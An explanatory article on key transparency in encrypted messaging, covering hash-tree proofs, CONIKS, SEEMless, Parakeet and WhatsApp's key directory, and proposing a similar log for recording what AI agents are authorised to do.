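# Key transparency in encrypted messaging as a model for logging AI agents' authority

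## How messaging apps hand out keys, and what it means to log them

Key transparency lets users of an encrypted messaging service check which cryptographic keys the service has assigned to their accounts. The service records those assignments in a log, and nobody can alter an old entry without leaving evidence. The log contains no messages. WhatsApp, Apple and Signal all run such systems. A similar log could record who has authorised which AI agents, meaning software that takes actions on someone's behalf, to do what. How well the idea would carry over depends largely on who checks the log and how often.

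### Public keys and the directory

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message, not the company that carries it. When someone installs a messaging app, the phone generates two mathematically linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to that user, but decrypting it takes the private key, which never leaves the phone. In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, an explainer for the messaging app Signal, Yen (2026) likens the public key to the address of a locked mailbox and the private key to the key that opens it. Real apps generate several pairs per user, but one pair is enough to follow the argument.

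A sender needs the recipient's public key, but the two may never have met. So the service runs a key directory, a server-side list that links each phone number or username to the public keys of that person's devices. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* calls such a directory a single point of failure. The company decides whose key each sender receives, even though it cannot read the messages.

Suppose Bob wants to write to Alice, and an attacker controls the directory server. A key substitution attack then runs like this:

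1. Alice's phone has uploaded her real public key, and the directory holds it.
2. The attacker generates a new key pair and keeps both halves.
3. Bob's phone requests the key for Alice's number. The server returns the attacker's public key.
4. Bob's phone encrypts the message with that key. The attacker decrypts it, reads it and perhaps changes it.
5. The attacker encrypts the result again, this time with Alice's real key, and forwards it.
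6. The server also gives Alice a false key for Bob, so the attacker can read Alice's replies too.

Neither phone shows anything odd, because the encryption worked as designed. Opinions differ on how hard the attack is. Yen calls it "a very advanced and unlikely attack", since an outsider would have to get past the security of a major cloud provider, or an insider would have to target a specific account. McMillion (2026), in *Key Transparency Architecture*, a draft from the body that writes internet standards, calls it extremely easy for the operator, because all messages pass through the operator's servers. Both can be right, since the attack is hard for an outsider but easy for the company or anyone who can compel it.

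### Comparing keys by hand

The older defence does not rely on the server. Each app computes a short code from the two public keys in a conversation, and the two people compare codes in person or over another channel. Signal calls this code a safety number. It has 60 digits, in twelve groups of five. *Safety number updates* (moxie0, 2016) explains that the number joins two 30-digit fingerprints, one for each person. In the attack above, Bob's phone uses Bob's real key and the false key for Alice, while Alice's phone uses her real key and the false key for Bob. The codes therefore differ, and comparing them exposes the attack.

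Comparing codes is a strong check that needs no log and no third party, but it takes a lot of work, and there is evidence that most users do not know about it or cannot manage it. A new phone or a reinstalled app usually means a new key, and then everyone who had compared codes with that person has to do it again. Groups take much more work because there is no group code, only one code for each pair of members. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of 100 needs 4,950 comparisons, according to Meta, which owns WhatsApp. If one member then buys a new phone, 99 of those comparisons are out of date.

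### Hash trees and what they prove

Key transparency replaces most of this work with a data structure called a hash tree, or Merkle tree. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string. Changing one character of the input changes the output, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same output.

Take a directory with four entries, for Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, in the order in which they joined. The server hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains:

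- g = H(a, b)
- h = H(c, d)
- tree head = H(g, h)

The tree head commits the server to the whole directory. If someone alters one digit of Bob's key, b changes, which changes g, which changes the tree head.

Suppose a client holds the tree head and wants to check whether Dave's entry is in the directory. The server sends the entry and two hashes, c and g. The client computes d from the entry, then h = H(c, d), then H(g, h). If the result equals the tree head, the entry is in the directory. The hashes c and g are called an inclusion proof. The proof grows by one hash each time the directory doubles in size, so a tree with a billion entries needs about thirty.

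An append-only proof works similarly, but compares the tree at two different times. Before Dave joined, the tree had three entries, and its head was H(g, c). A client that remembers this old head receives c, d and g. It checks that H(g, c) gives the old head and that H(g, H(c, d)) gives the new one. Both calculations use the same g and c, so the first three entries cannot have changed. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the general procedure and limits the proof's length, which is at most 31 hashes for a billion entries.

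Their specification concerns the web, where such logs were first used. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate in which a company called a certification authority vouches that a key belongs to the bank's domain name. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), that break-in motivated Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that collect certificates as authorities issue them. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed evidence that at least two logs have received it. The logs give a domain's owner a chance to discover a bad certificate, but they do not stop an authority from issuing one.

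A messaging directory needs search and privacy, which certificate logs lack. It needs search because key logs are too large for a phone to download. Apple reported that the largest certificate logs had gathered about two billion entries in four years, while its own key log received more than that every week. It needs privacy because the entries concern people's phone numbers. WhatsApp's *Key Transparency Overview* (2023) describes a common answer to both needs. An entry's position in the tree depends on the phone number and the version of the key, so a client knows where to look and the server cannot file two rival values for the same version under one tree head. The server computes the position with a verifiable random function, a keyed function whose output hides its input. Someone who sees the position therefore cannot work out the phone number, but the server can prove that it computed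 the position correctly.

### Split views

All these proofs start from a tree head, which the client gets from the server. A dishonest server could keep two trees, showing Alice the one with her real key and Bob the one with the attacker's key. Both trees are well formed, and every proof verifies. This is called a split view, a fork, or equivocation. Laurie and colleagues concede that certificate logs are vulnerable to this attack, so they say users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

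Alice and Bob can't safely compare their tree heads in the chat, because the chat runs through the server under suspicion. If the server has already swapped their keys, it can rewrite the tree heads on the way. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026) describe this problem in *Fortress* and note that every earlier design relies on outside help to avoid it, such as a public bulletin board, a blockchain or a separate channel for comparing tree heads. Their own protocol does without these, though users must occasionally meet a contact or reach one by some other route, and the analysis assumes that all users are always online.

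McMillion lists three practical options. An outside organisation can watch the log grow and sign its tree heads. A client can query the log anonymously, so that the server cannot choose which version to show that particular client. Or users can gossip, which means comparing tree heads directly, for instance by scanning a code from each other's screens. Gossip works only if the comparisons eventually connect all the users. Otherwise the server can divide them into groups that never compare tree heads with each other, and show each group its own tree.

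Clients accept a new tree head only if it is consistent with the last one they received, so a server that has shown different clients conflicting histories must keep those histories separate permanently. If someone finds two conflicting tree heads, the server's signatures on them are proof of misconduct that anyone can verify.

### Lookup, owner monitoring and auditing

Checking a key directory involves three different activities, and it is easy to credit one of them with what only another can do.

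When Bob looks up his contact Alice, his phone fetches her key together with an inclusion proof, which shows that the key is in the log. This catches a server that gives Bob a key it never logged, but not one that logged a false key, because the proof for that key is also valid. Bob may notice that Alice's key has changed since last month, but a new phone also changes the key and is by far the more common cause. Yen advises asking Alice through another channel.

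In owner monitoring, Alice's phone regularly checks her own entry in the log. The phone generated the real keys, so it can recognise a false one, which neither Bob nor any outside organisation can do from the log alone. The check cannot help if the server shows Alice a different tree from the one it shows others. It also detects a false key only after the key has been published, so an attacker whose key was in the directory for an afternoon has already read that afternoon's messages. An attacker may also try to avoid detection by logging the false key, waiting for Bob to fetch it, and then restoring the real one before Alice's phone checks. For this reason, McMillion's scheme for logs without an outside auditor has Bob's phone later recheck any very recent entry it relied on, to make sure the entry did not vanish before Alice could see it.

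The most obvious weakness is that owners may not check the logs, or may check them badly. Between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Fina submitted the certificates to the public logs. Cloudflare runs a service that warns customers about unauthorized certificates, but it missed these until outsiders pointed them out in September 2025. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and the alerts were so noisy that the company had not switched them on for all its domains. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Yang and Nakarikanti, in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, quote a customer who turned the alerts off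 after a stream of routine renewals and said "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end". Cloudflare responded by recording the keys it generates for customers and no longer sending alerts about those.

A phone is better placed than most domain owners to check the log, because it already has the list of keys to expect. It can compare the log with that list itself and alert its owner only when something does not match.

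Auditing checks the log as a whole. An auditor verifies that each new version only adds to the previous one, and signs a single tree head for each version. If clients refuse tree heads without that signature, the server can neither rewrite history nor maintain a split view for long, unless the auditor colludes with it. The auditor cannot judge whether an entry is true. McMillion's draft gives it disguised names and sealed values, from which it can learn how many changes occurred, in what order and roughly when. Even if it could see the names, it could not tell whether a key belongs to Alice's phone. A false key therefore passes the audit if the server logs it correctly. If owners do not monitor their own entries, auditing ensures only that everyone sees the same directory, including any false entries.

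### Bindings and content

Such a log holds bindings, each of which links a name to a key. It has no record of what Alice wrote, to whom, or when. Meta points out that a list of public keys gives nobody access to messages, because the private keys stay on the devices. A change of key does suggest a new phone or a reinstalled app, which is one reason for disguising the names. But bindings reveal far less than a log of messages would, and there are far fewer bindings than messages. The log cannot show what anyone did with a key, or who is holding the phone. If a thief takes over Alice's account and registers a new device, the log will correctly list the thief's key as the account's key. Yen says that key transparency does not verify the identity of the person who controls an account.

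For AI agents, the counterpart of a binding would be a grant, an entry recording that agent A may act for principal P, the person or organisation it serves, within a stated scope and for a stated time. For example, P might allow A to spend up to $200 on train tickets until the end of March. The log would hold that permission but not each purchase. A ticket seller deciding whether to deal with A would be in Bob's position, and P would be in Alice's. Drafts of similar logs exist, including Hood's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), whose entries cover an agent's creation, changes of status and revocation. A survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), also separates the question of who acts for whom from the limits on the authority passed along. Even a full record of actions does not replace a record of authority. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI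 Systems*, prove that if an agent works under two delegations at once, ordinary logs of its actions can look identical whichever delegation each action belonged to. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that many systems do not even distinguish the agent from the user, and often log an agent's request as if the user had made it. A log of grants would also be incomplete by itself, because it would show P that A had permission to buy train tickets but not how many A had bought.

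## CONIKS, the 2015 design for a public log of keys

CONIKS, short for "continuous identity and key management system", is a design for a key directory that users' devices can check. Melara, Blankstein and colleagues presented it in *CONIKS* (2015), along with a prototype chat program. According to *OPTIKS* (Len, Chase and colleagues, 2024), CONIKS was the first key transparency system to keep the directory's contents private, and Apple's Contact Key Verification builds on it. Since 2023, WhatsApp's key directory has drawn on two successors to CONIKS, SEEMless and Parakeet.

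### Why a certificate log would not do

Certificate Transparency logs list certificates in order of arrival, so a bank checking whether someone has obtained a false certificate for its domain must read the whole log or hire a monitoring service to read it. Melara and colleagues thought that a website owner might pay for this, or get it as an extra from the authority that sold it the certificate, but they could not see who would do it for free for an ordinary person with a chat account. The monitor would also have to be independent of the messaging company, and there are hundreds of thousands of email and chat providers, most of them too small for any outsider to watch.

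The other problem is privacy. Anyone can read a certificate log, and many messaging providers would not want to publish a list of their users. Replacing each username with its hash doesn't help much, because an outsider can hash a long list of likely usernames and look for matches. Melara and colleagues point out this weakness in Enhanced Certificate Transparency, a proposal from about the same time that extended certificate logs to encrypted email.

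### Consistency instead of correctness

A certificate authority is supposed to vouch for correctness, meaning that the key filed under Alice's name belongs to Alice. CONIKS aims for consistency instead. In their conference talk *CONIKS*, Melara, Blankstein and colleagues define consistency by two conditions: Alice's key today is the same as her key yesterday, and the key she sees for herself is the key everyone else sees. Alice may still change her key, so the first condition rules out only changes she did not expect.

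Melara's (2014) master's thesis, *CONIKS*, which preceded the paper, argues for checking consistency instead of correctness. Establishing correctness requires someone to verify who Alice is, cheaply enough for a free chat account, and even commercial authorities have issued certificates for large companies to impostors. Software can check consistency without verifying anyone's identity. Melara adds that the question of who should control bob@example.com has no correct answer in advance, but people expect that the name won't change hands without warning.

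That last argument works well for a username that Bob made up, but it is weaker for a name that already means something outside the directory, such as a company's support address. If an impostor registers that name first, CONIKS will consistently show everyone the impostor's key. Melara leaves this problem to word of mouth, with Bob learning Alice's username from Alice or from a friend he trusts, as he does now.

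Consistency is useful to Bob only together with owner monitoring, since everyone might consistently see a false key.

### Building the directory

The directory is a Merkle prefix tree, a hash tree in which each entry's index, a long string of zeros and ones, determines the path to it. The path starts at the top, takes one branch for a 0 and the other for a 1, and ends as soon as no other entry shares it. If Bob's index starts with 000 and nobody else's does, his entry may be only three steps down. In a directory of four billion users, it would be about 32 steps down.

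Each name has only one possible place in the tree, so Alice's phone can check her entry with one short proof and ignore the rest. The provider can also prove that a name is absent by showing that its path ends at an empty node or at another user's entry. Without such proofs, a dishonest provider could tell Bob that Alice had never registered a key, and Bob might fall back on a less secure method.

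The provider computes the index i from the username u:

- i = H(VUF(u))

A verifiable unpredictable function (VUF) is a simpler relative of the verifiable random function and hides usernames in much the same way. It must give exactly one output for each username. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, so a provider that used one could compute two valid places for Alice and file a different key in each.

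The CONIKS paper's appendix took a function of this kind from older work, along with a security error that Sharon Goldberg and Leonid Reyzin later found. Melara, Blankstein and colleagues corrected the error in a revision of the draft they had first posted in December 2014.

The entry holds a commitment to Alice's keys. In its simplest form, a commitment is a hash of some data together with a random number, and the provider opens it by revealing both. Until then, even someone who knows Alice's place in the tree can't use the hash to test a guess about her keys. The provider computes the hash of an entry, or leaf, as follows, where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end:

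- leaf = H(k_leaf ‖ k_n ‖ i ‖ ℓ ‖ commit(name_i ‖ keys_i))

The constant k_leaf marks this node as a leaf rather than an empty place. The provider picks k_n at random for the whole tree, and ℓ is the leaf's depth. Including these values in the hash makes it harder for a provider to prepare two different entries with the same hash, because a search aimed at one place in one tree is useless anywhere else. The commitment includes the username in case the provider has rigged the index function so that two usernames share an index. A provider can hide how many users it has by adding dummy entries, which look real from outside.

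At regular intervals the provider makes the latest changes to the tree and signs its root. Each published version is an epoch, and the paper's cost estimates assume one an hour. The signed tree root for epoch t is:

- STR_t = Sign(t ‖ t_prev ‖ root_t ‖ H(STR_prev) ‖ P)

Here t_prev is the number of the previous epoch and STR_prev is its signed root. P summarises the provider's policies, including the public key for checking indices and perhaps the time when the next epoch is due. Every signed root contains a hash of the one before, so the latest root commits the provider to the entire sequence. A provider that starts a split view therefore has to maintain it permanently.

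The sequence shows which roots the provider signed and in what order, but not that each tree only added to the last, which would take an append-only proof. A provider could replace Alice's key at two o'clock and put the real one back at three, and the sequence of roots would look normal. This is the main weakness that later designs tried to fix. Len and colleagues explain that CONIKS gives auditors very little to do, but in exchange requires every client to check its own key in every epoch.

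Hourly epochs also mean that a new user might wait an hour before anyone could look up her key. Melara and colleagues considered epochs of a few seconds, and decided against them because of the load on servers and phones. Instead the provider can issue a temporary binding for the new key k:

- TB = Sign(STR_t, i, k)

This is the provider's signed promise to put the key into the next tree. If the key is missing at the next epoch, Alice's phone has evidence that the provider broke the promise. The promise does not prevent a split view in the meantime, as the project acknowledges in *Research*, its list of open problems.

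### Who checks, and when

To register, Alice's phone generates a key pair and asks the provider to file the public key under her username. If the name is free, the provider returns a temporary binding, which is a promise to add the key to the log at the next epoch. The phone then checks that the provider has done so.

When Bob writes to Alice, his phone looks up her key. The provider returns the key with an inclusion proof, the opened commitment, the proof of her index and the current signed root. If this root is newer than the last one his phone audited, the phone audits again before sending the message.

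Owners monitor their own entries with the same lookup. Alice's phone requests her entry in the background every epoch and alerts her only if it changes unexpectedly.

In the CONIKS design, providers audit each other. At the start of each epoch, a provider sends its new signed root to the other providers, which verify the signature and the hash of the previous root. A phone then picks one or more of these auditors at random, asks which root they have seen, and compares it with the one it received. This random choice prevents a dishonest provider from knowing in advance which auditors it needs to deceive. An auditor stores less than a kilobyte for each provider, so one machine could follow thousands of providers.

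A phone that has been off for a while has to check every epoch it missed, since a false key may have appeared in any of them and later been replaced. This works as long as the phone eventually comes back online. Someone who has given up an account will probably never check it again, so the provider can replace the key without anyone checking. Len and colleagues address this in OPTIKS with an additional tree that permanently records which accounts are closed.

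### Lost phones and the default policy

If Alice loses her only phone, she also loses her private key and can't sign a request for a new one. CONIKS offers two policies for key changes, and only one lets her register a new key without that signature.

Under the default policy, the provider accepts a new key if the old key has signed it, but also accepts unsigned requests. With an unsigned request, Alice proves who she is in some other way, such as with a password, and gets her username back. But the provider can make the same change without any request and claim that Alice asked for it. The resulting entry looks just like an honest reset to Bob and to auditors, and only Alice knows for certain that she didn't ask for the change.

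Alice also can't prove that she didn't request a key change. A split view leaves two conflicting signed roots as evidence, but here it is only her word against the provider's. An honest provider can't disprove a false accusation either, because a password login doesn't produce a signature that it could show to others. Yadav, Gosain and colleagues (2022) note in *Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging* that key transparency in general detects some impersonation attacks without yielding proof of them.

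Under the strict policy, Alice's old key must sign every change, and other people's phones reject any new key that lacks this signature. The provider can no longer swap her key without everyone's software detecting it. But if Alice loses her only phone, she loses the username forever, and an attacker who later recovers the old private key might take it over. To prevent this, Melara and colleagues suggest letting the provider place a "tombstone" on the name, which closes it permanently. This requires little extra trust, because a provider can always make an account unusable.

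New devices raise the same problem, because most chat apps let people add a second device by logging in with a password, which creates a key that no existing key has signed. Alice's first phone can't determine whether that key belongs to her new laptop or to an eavesdropper, so it has to prompt her. Under the strict policy, an existing device must sign the new key. This requires people to pair the devices by hand, which they find cumbersome and get wrong.

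A separate pair of policies governs who may see a key. By default, anyone who knows Alice's username can look up her public keys. Under the strict policy, she encrypts them so that only people she has given a secret can read them, but anyone can still verify that her entry is consistent.

An early version of CONIKS always required the old key to sign a key change, and Melara's thesis made that signature part of the definition of a valid change. Melara's 2016 blog post for Princeton CITP, *Why Making Johnny's Key Management Transparent is So Challenging*, explains that the team came to allow unsigned changes by default because engineers at messaging companies had asked for something friendlier to users. The concession is understandable, since a messaging app that permanently locks out everyone who loses a phone wouldn't keep many users. But it means that for most people the security of the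 system depends on whether Alice reads a warning and recognises that something is wrong. The prototype did not support key changes, so it offers no evidence on how well that works.

### What it costs

The paper estimates the overhead for a very large provider with about 2^32 (4.3 billion) users. It assumes that up to 1% of them change or add a key each day, or about 1.8 million changes an hour, which it rounds up to 2^21. With the prototype's elliptic-curve signatures, a hash takes 32 bytes, a signature 64 bytes, and the proof of an index 96 bytes.

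| Task | Calculation | Download |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one contact | 33 × 32 + 96 + 64 | 1,216 bytes |
| Monitor one's own key for one epoch | 21 × 32 + 64 | 736 bytes |
| Monitor one's own key for a day | 24 × 736 | 17,664 bytes |
| Audit one provider for a day | 24 × 104 | 2,496 bytes |

A lookup needs 33 hashes because the path through the tree is about 32 steps long. The formula printed in the paper omits the 64-byte signature and gives 1,152 bytes, but the total beside it is right. Monitoring takes less data because Alice's phone already has the previous hour's path and downloads only the hashes that have changed. If 2^21 entries change at random places, about 21 hashes on her path will be new. An auditor needs only the signature, the root and an 8-byte timestamp.

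The paper gives the daily figure for monitoring as 17.6 kB in the introduction and a table, but as 19.1 kB in the running text, without explanation. The formula supports the lower number. Both are smaller than a small photograph. A phone that has been off for 30 days would need about 530 kB to catch up, assuming the provider still has all 720 old trees.

Checking the proofs is fast too. On a 2015-era laptop, verifying the hashes in a proof from a directory of 10 million users took 159 microseconds, and verifying the signature took about 400. Phones would be slower, but Melara and colleagues did not expect this to matter.

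Melara and colleagues tested the server at a smaller scale than the estimates assumed. They inserted 1,000 new entries into a tree with 10 million users and measured how long one machine took to compute the next version. The average over ten runs was 2.6 seconds. (The slides for the talk give 2.6 milliseconds, which must be a slip.) The paper describes 1,000 insertions as about three times the expected load for an epoch, but that doesn't fit its own assumptions. If 1% of 10 million users change keys each day, about 4,200 changes arrive every hour. If the time grows in proportion, the machine would still process them in about 11 seconds, well within the hour. The paper says that billions of users would simply require more machines, because the work divides easily, but the team did not test this.

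Storage looks like a bigger problem in hindsight. Len and colleagues calculate that the data a CONIKS provider keeps grows with the number of users multiplied by the number of epochs, and hourly epochs add up to 8,760 a year. They also want epochs of about a second, so that new keys take effect almost immediately. A client that has to check its key in every epoch would then have to check about once a second.

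### How many checks expose a split view

An appendix to the paper gives the probability that Alice and Bob will notice that the provider is showing them different trees. Suppose the provider shows Alice root A and shows Bob root B, whose tree contains a false key for Alice. It must also show each auditor a root. If it shows A to all of them, Bob will discover the conflict the first time he asks any auditor. So the provider does better to show A to a fraction f of the auditors and B to the rest.

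Alice and Bob each ask k auditors at random. Alice notices nothing if all of hers have seen A, which has probability f^k. Bob notices nothing if all of his have seen B, which has probability (1 − f)^k. The chance that both miss the attack is therefore:

- (f(1 − f))^k

This probability is largest when f is one half, where it equals (1/4)^k. If each user makes five checks, the provider escapes detection about once in a thousand attempts.

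Some auditors may be in league with the provider. If a fraction p of them tell Alice and Bob whatever each expects to hear, the chance of missing the attack rises to at most:

- ((1 + p)/2)^(2k)

If Alice and Bob make five checks each, they detect the split view 99.7% of the time when a tenth of the auditors are corrupt, and about 94% of the time when half are. One check each is enough if they agree on an auditor they both trust and that auditor is honest.

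These numbers are reassuring, but they hold only if there are many auditors who don't work together. If a provider has only one auditor and it colludes, p equals 1 and the formula gives a 100% chance of missing the attack, however often Alice and Bob ask. Melara and colleagues thought large-scale collusion unlikely because the many messaging providers had different business models and operated under different legal systems. That would be a good reason if the providers audited one another.

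### What the design takes for granted

CONIKS assumes that users' devices are trustworthy. Malware on Alice's phone can read her messages even if the directory lists the correct keys. At least one of her devices must have a reasonably accurate clock and secure storage for the results of earlier checks. Her phone must also already have the provider's public key, which it uses to verify every signed root. The paper leaves the distribution of providers' keys to some other system.

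CONIKS also assumes that the provider has a reputation to protect. It can expose an attack, but it cannot stop a provider that is willing to attack its users openly or a government that forces a provider to cooperate. Users would see the same evidence of a forced attack as of any other, so they couldn't tell from it who had ordered the attack. Melara and colleagues suggest that the log might help a provider resist such an order in an American court, because complying would produce public evidence that harms its business. They note that legal experts disagree about this argument.

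If Alice's phone finds two conflicting roots, it has to get them to someone else to raise the alarm, so the design assumes a network connection that the provider cannot reliably block. According to the paper, CONIKS cannot ensure security without one. The paper suggests sending the evidence to other providers, including it in messages to other users or posting it on social media, and in desperate cases carrying it out by hand or using physical mail. It leaves the procedure for future work.

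Nobody has found a way to avoid this assumption. Kucherenko and colleagues argue that any protocol needs at least one contact outside the server's channels each time a user loses her keys and starts again. Their protocol, Fortress, normally requires only this minimum while the server is honest.

A provider might also stop answering. If it announces when the next epoch is due, a client can notice that the epoch is late, but this doesn't prove misconduct because servers sometimes go down for innocent reasons. Under CONIKS, each client decides how much delay to tolerate. Alice can also try sending her queries through another provider, although a determined provider can ignore every query about her name.

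### Early projects, 2014 to 2022

Keybase, a public directory of keys that was new in 2014, handled both privacy and correctness differently. According to Keybase's *Server*, each user has a public chain of signed statements, such as one that adds a phone or claims a Twitter account. Each statement includes a hash of the previous one, and a single hash tree covers all the chains. If Joe claims a Twitter account, he posts a matching statement there, and other people's software checks for it. This gives them some reason to think the key belongs to the Joe they know. Melara's thesis objected that Keybase and Twitter could collude to show a chosen victim a false key and a matching tweet.

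To guard against split views, Keybase began writing its tree root to the Bitcoin blockchain on 16 June 2014, and later switched to the Stellar blockchain. The company called itself "unforkable", but this was true only for people whose software checked Keybase's root against the blockchain. Keybase also invited outsiders to run copies of its data, which might one day serve as auditors, but said at the time that it knew of none. According to lecture slides from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), the company's venture-capital funding pushed it towards a central server.

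The 2015 talk announced that Yahoo and Google were adopting CONIKS for their encrypted email projects. Between November 2014 and October 2015, the team discussed the design with engineers at Google, Yahoo, Apple and Open Whisper Systems, the group that then developed Signal. Judging by Melara's 2016 post, these discussions went less smoothly than the announcement suggests.

The engineers liked being able to detect tampering, but they worried about what would happen afterwards. If an auditor found two conflicting roots, both signed by the company, the evidence would look the same whether an outside attacker had broken into the server, an employee had gone rogue, or the software had a bug. Users might then leave for a competitor with no known incidents, perhaps because it had no log that could reveal them. The engineers also worried that detection after the fact might not be enough, and they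 saw account recovery as one of the main barriers to deployment.

Mutual auditing also proved difficult. Email providers have to exchange messages with one another, so they might also exchange signed roots. Closed services such as iMessage and Signal have no such relationship with their competitors, so each would need an outside auditor that both the company and its users trusted.

Princeton CITP's post treats warnings as the biggest obstacle. A phone will report an unexpected key when its owner has reinstalled the app, and may report conflicting roots when a clock is wrong. CONIKS can make sure that Alice's phone checks every hour, but someone still has to act on what it finds. If users ignore the warnings, as some of Cloudflare's customers ignored certificate alerts, a malicious provider can get away with an attack that the software detected.

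Google nevertheless carried on for a while and released Key Transparency, an open-source prototype that combined ideas from CONIKS and Certificate Transparency (Hurst and Belvin, 2017, *Security Through Transparency*). Hurst and Belvin hoped for a network of directories that would audit each other. The software also made some progress on account recovery. According to the project's documentation, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *google/keytransparency*, every change to an account carried a signature, and the log recorded whether the signature came from the user's key, the provider's or that of a separate reset service. Bob could therefore see that Alice's latest key came from a reset, but not whether Alice had asked for it.

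In February 2017, Google announced in *E2EMail research project has left the nest* that it was handing E2EMail, the email project meant to use such a directory, to volunteers. Tom's Hardware reported that the code had not been updated for almost a year and that Yahoo had left the project earlier. Developers continued to work on Key Transparency until July 2021. Google's repository is now archived, and the software is still labelled a work in progress on its front page.

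In 2022, Yadav and colleagues found that secure messaging providers had neither adopted public logs nor begun to audit each other. They saw no evidence that providers would cooperate on auditing or that third parties would volunteer to do it, so they proposed that phones also do the auditing. In their preferred design, phones query the log anonymously and repeatedly, and the longer an attack lasts, the more likely the server is to give somebody the wrong version of the log.

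## WhatsApp's key directory since 2023

Meta announced a public key log for WhatsApp in April 2023, not long after Yadav and colleagues reported that messaging providers had not adopted such logs. It already covered every account, on every kind of phone. Fischer, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore*, call it the first large-scale key transparency system in a popular chat app. It runs on an open-source library called the Auditable Key Directory (AKD), which follows the SEEMless design and borrows ideas from Parakeet. Both designs try to fix a weakness in CONIKS, which requires phones to check too often.

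### Keeping every version of a key

CONIKS overwrites a user's key whenever it changes, so a phone that skips an epoch can miss a false key that was added and then replaced. Phones therefore have to check every epoch, and Stanford lecture slides on the two systems attribute the long epochs in CONIKS to this requirement.

Chase, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *SEEMless*, start from the observation that people constantly replace their keys, often with nothing cryptographic to connect the new key to the old one. In their design the server never overwrites anything. Each version of a key gets its own entry, and so does the retirement of each version. Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2023), in *Parakeet*, give the labels. When Alice joins, the server adds one entry:

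- Alice|1, which holds her first key

When she buys a new phone, it adds two more in the same epoch:

- Alice|2, which holds her second key
- Alice|1|stale, which is empty and marks version 1 as out of date

To convince Bob that he has Alice's current key, the server proves that Alice|2 is in the tree and that Alice|2|stale is not.

Suppose the server substitutes a false key for one afternoon. It has to add Alice|3 with the attacker's key, along with Alice|2|stale. To restore the real key, it has to add Alice|4 and Alice|3|stale. All four entries stay in the tree. If Alice's phone requests her key history a month later, it will find a version 3 that it never created and the epoch in which the server added it. With one-minute epochs, a CONIKS phone that had been off for 30 days would have to check 43,200 epochs, while a SEEMless phone would make one request.

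The history check also has to rule out versions that the server is hiding from Alice. If her key is at version 5, the server might have created a version 6 or a version 300 to show to Bob. Her phone requires proof that versions 6 and 7 do not exist, and neither does any version numbered with a power of two from 8 up to the current epoch number. It can stop there because nobody can have more versions than there have been epochs. In the millionth epoch, this comes to 19 proofs of absence instead of nearly a million. The phone can skip the numbers in between because Bob's phone will accept version 300 only if the server also proves that version 256 exists.

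### More work for auditors

All this depends on the server being unable to remove entries. If it could alter the tree freely for a single epoch, it could delete Alice|3, Alice|4 and the two stale marks that came with them. Alice|2 would again look current, and her history would show no trace of the deleted versions. So somebody has to verify in every epoch that the new tree still contains everything in the old one.

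In CONIKS, owners' constant checks made this unnecessary. In SEEMless, auditors do the job, and Malvai and colleagues explicitly assume that at least one honest auditor checks the update in every epoch. These auditors must also download far more data than CONIKS auditors, who need only about a hundred bytes per epoch. An append-only proof grows with the number of changes, and at WhatsApp each one takes up about 200 megabytes, according to *WhatsApp Key Transparency*, slides by Lawlor and Lewi, two of the company's engineers. At one proof every five minutes, an auditor would download about 58 gigabytes a day. Anyone may do this, and the AKD library includes a tool for it, but it is impractical on a phone.

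Someone also has to make sure that all users see the same root. Parakeet proposes a group of witnesses, each of which verifies the update and signs at most one root per epoch. With four witnesses, of which one may be dishonest, a phone accepts a root only if three have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both. At least one of those two is honest and would not sign a second root in the same epoch, so the conflicting roots cannot both be accepted. In general, 3f + 1 witnesses can tolerate f dishonest ones if phones require 2f + 1 signatures.

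Malvai and colleagues prefer witnesses to gossip because phones are often offline and an attacker can isolate a chosen victim. They also prefer witnesses to a blockchain, partly because Bitcoin takes tens of minutes to settle an entry. WhatsApp has only one outside auditor and witness, the internet company Cloudflare, so f, the number of dishonest witnesses the system can tolerate, is zero.

### Deleting old keys

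A directory that never deletes anything keeps growing, and SEEMless grew faster because it also stored old states of its tree. Malvai and colleagues estimated that SEEMless would need about 27 terabytes within the first year if WhatsApp users created or changed about 10 million keys a day. Parakeet writes the epoch number into each entry, so the server can keep one tree and discard its earlier states. They expected Parakeet to need roughly 850 gigabytes for a billion users, extrapolating from tests with up to about five million.

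Even so, the tree grows with every key change. There is also a legal problem, since people who close their accounts may have a right to have their data erased, for instance under European data protection law.

Deletion again lets the server pass off an old key as current, a danger that SEEMless had removed. Suppose Alice has used her tenth key for years. The server deletes Alice|10 and Alice|9|stale on the grounds that they are old, and version 9 looks current again. Bob fetches version 9, perhaps a key from a phone that Alice has since sold. The server puts both entries back before Alice's phone checks. An auditor could catch this by remembering every deleted label, but would then need about as much storage as the server.

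Parakeet addresses this by deleting entries in two stages. The server first marks entries with a "tombstone", and auditors verify that every marked entry is old enough. In a later epoch the server deletes them, and auditors verify that only marked entries have disappeared. Alice's phone must check her history at least once between the two stages to notice a tombstone on a key she still uses. Owners therefore have a deadline again, though a much looser one than in CONIKS. If the server deletes data once a year, one well-timed check a year is enough. An owner who misses it loses the guarantee for that period.

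According to its 2023 white paper, WhatsApp "tombstones" an entry by overwriting the stored key with a fixed value but leaving the hash in the tree, so the tree remains append-only. Anyone can still see that the entry exists, but nobody can recover the key from it. WhatsApp does this when a user removes a device, and after a retention period for keys no longer in use. When a user deletes an account, WhatsApp tombstones all its entries, including the latest.

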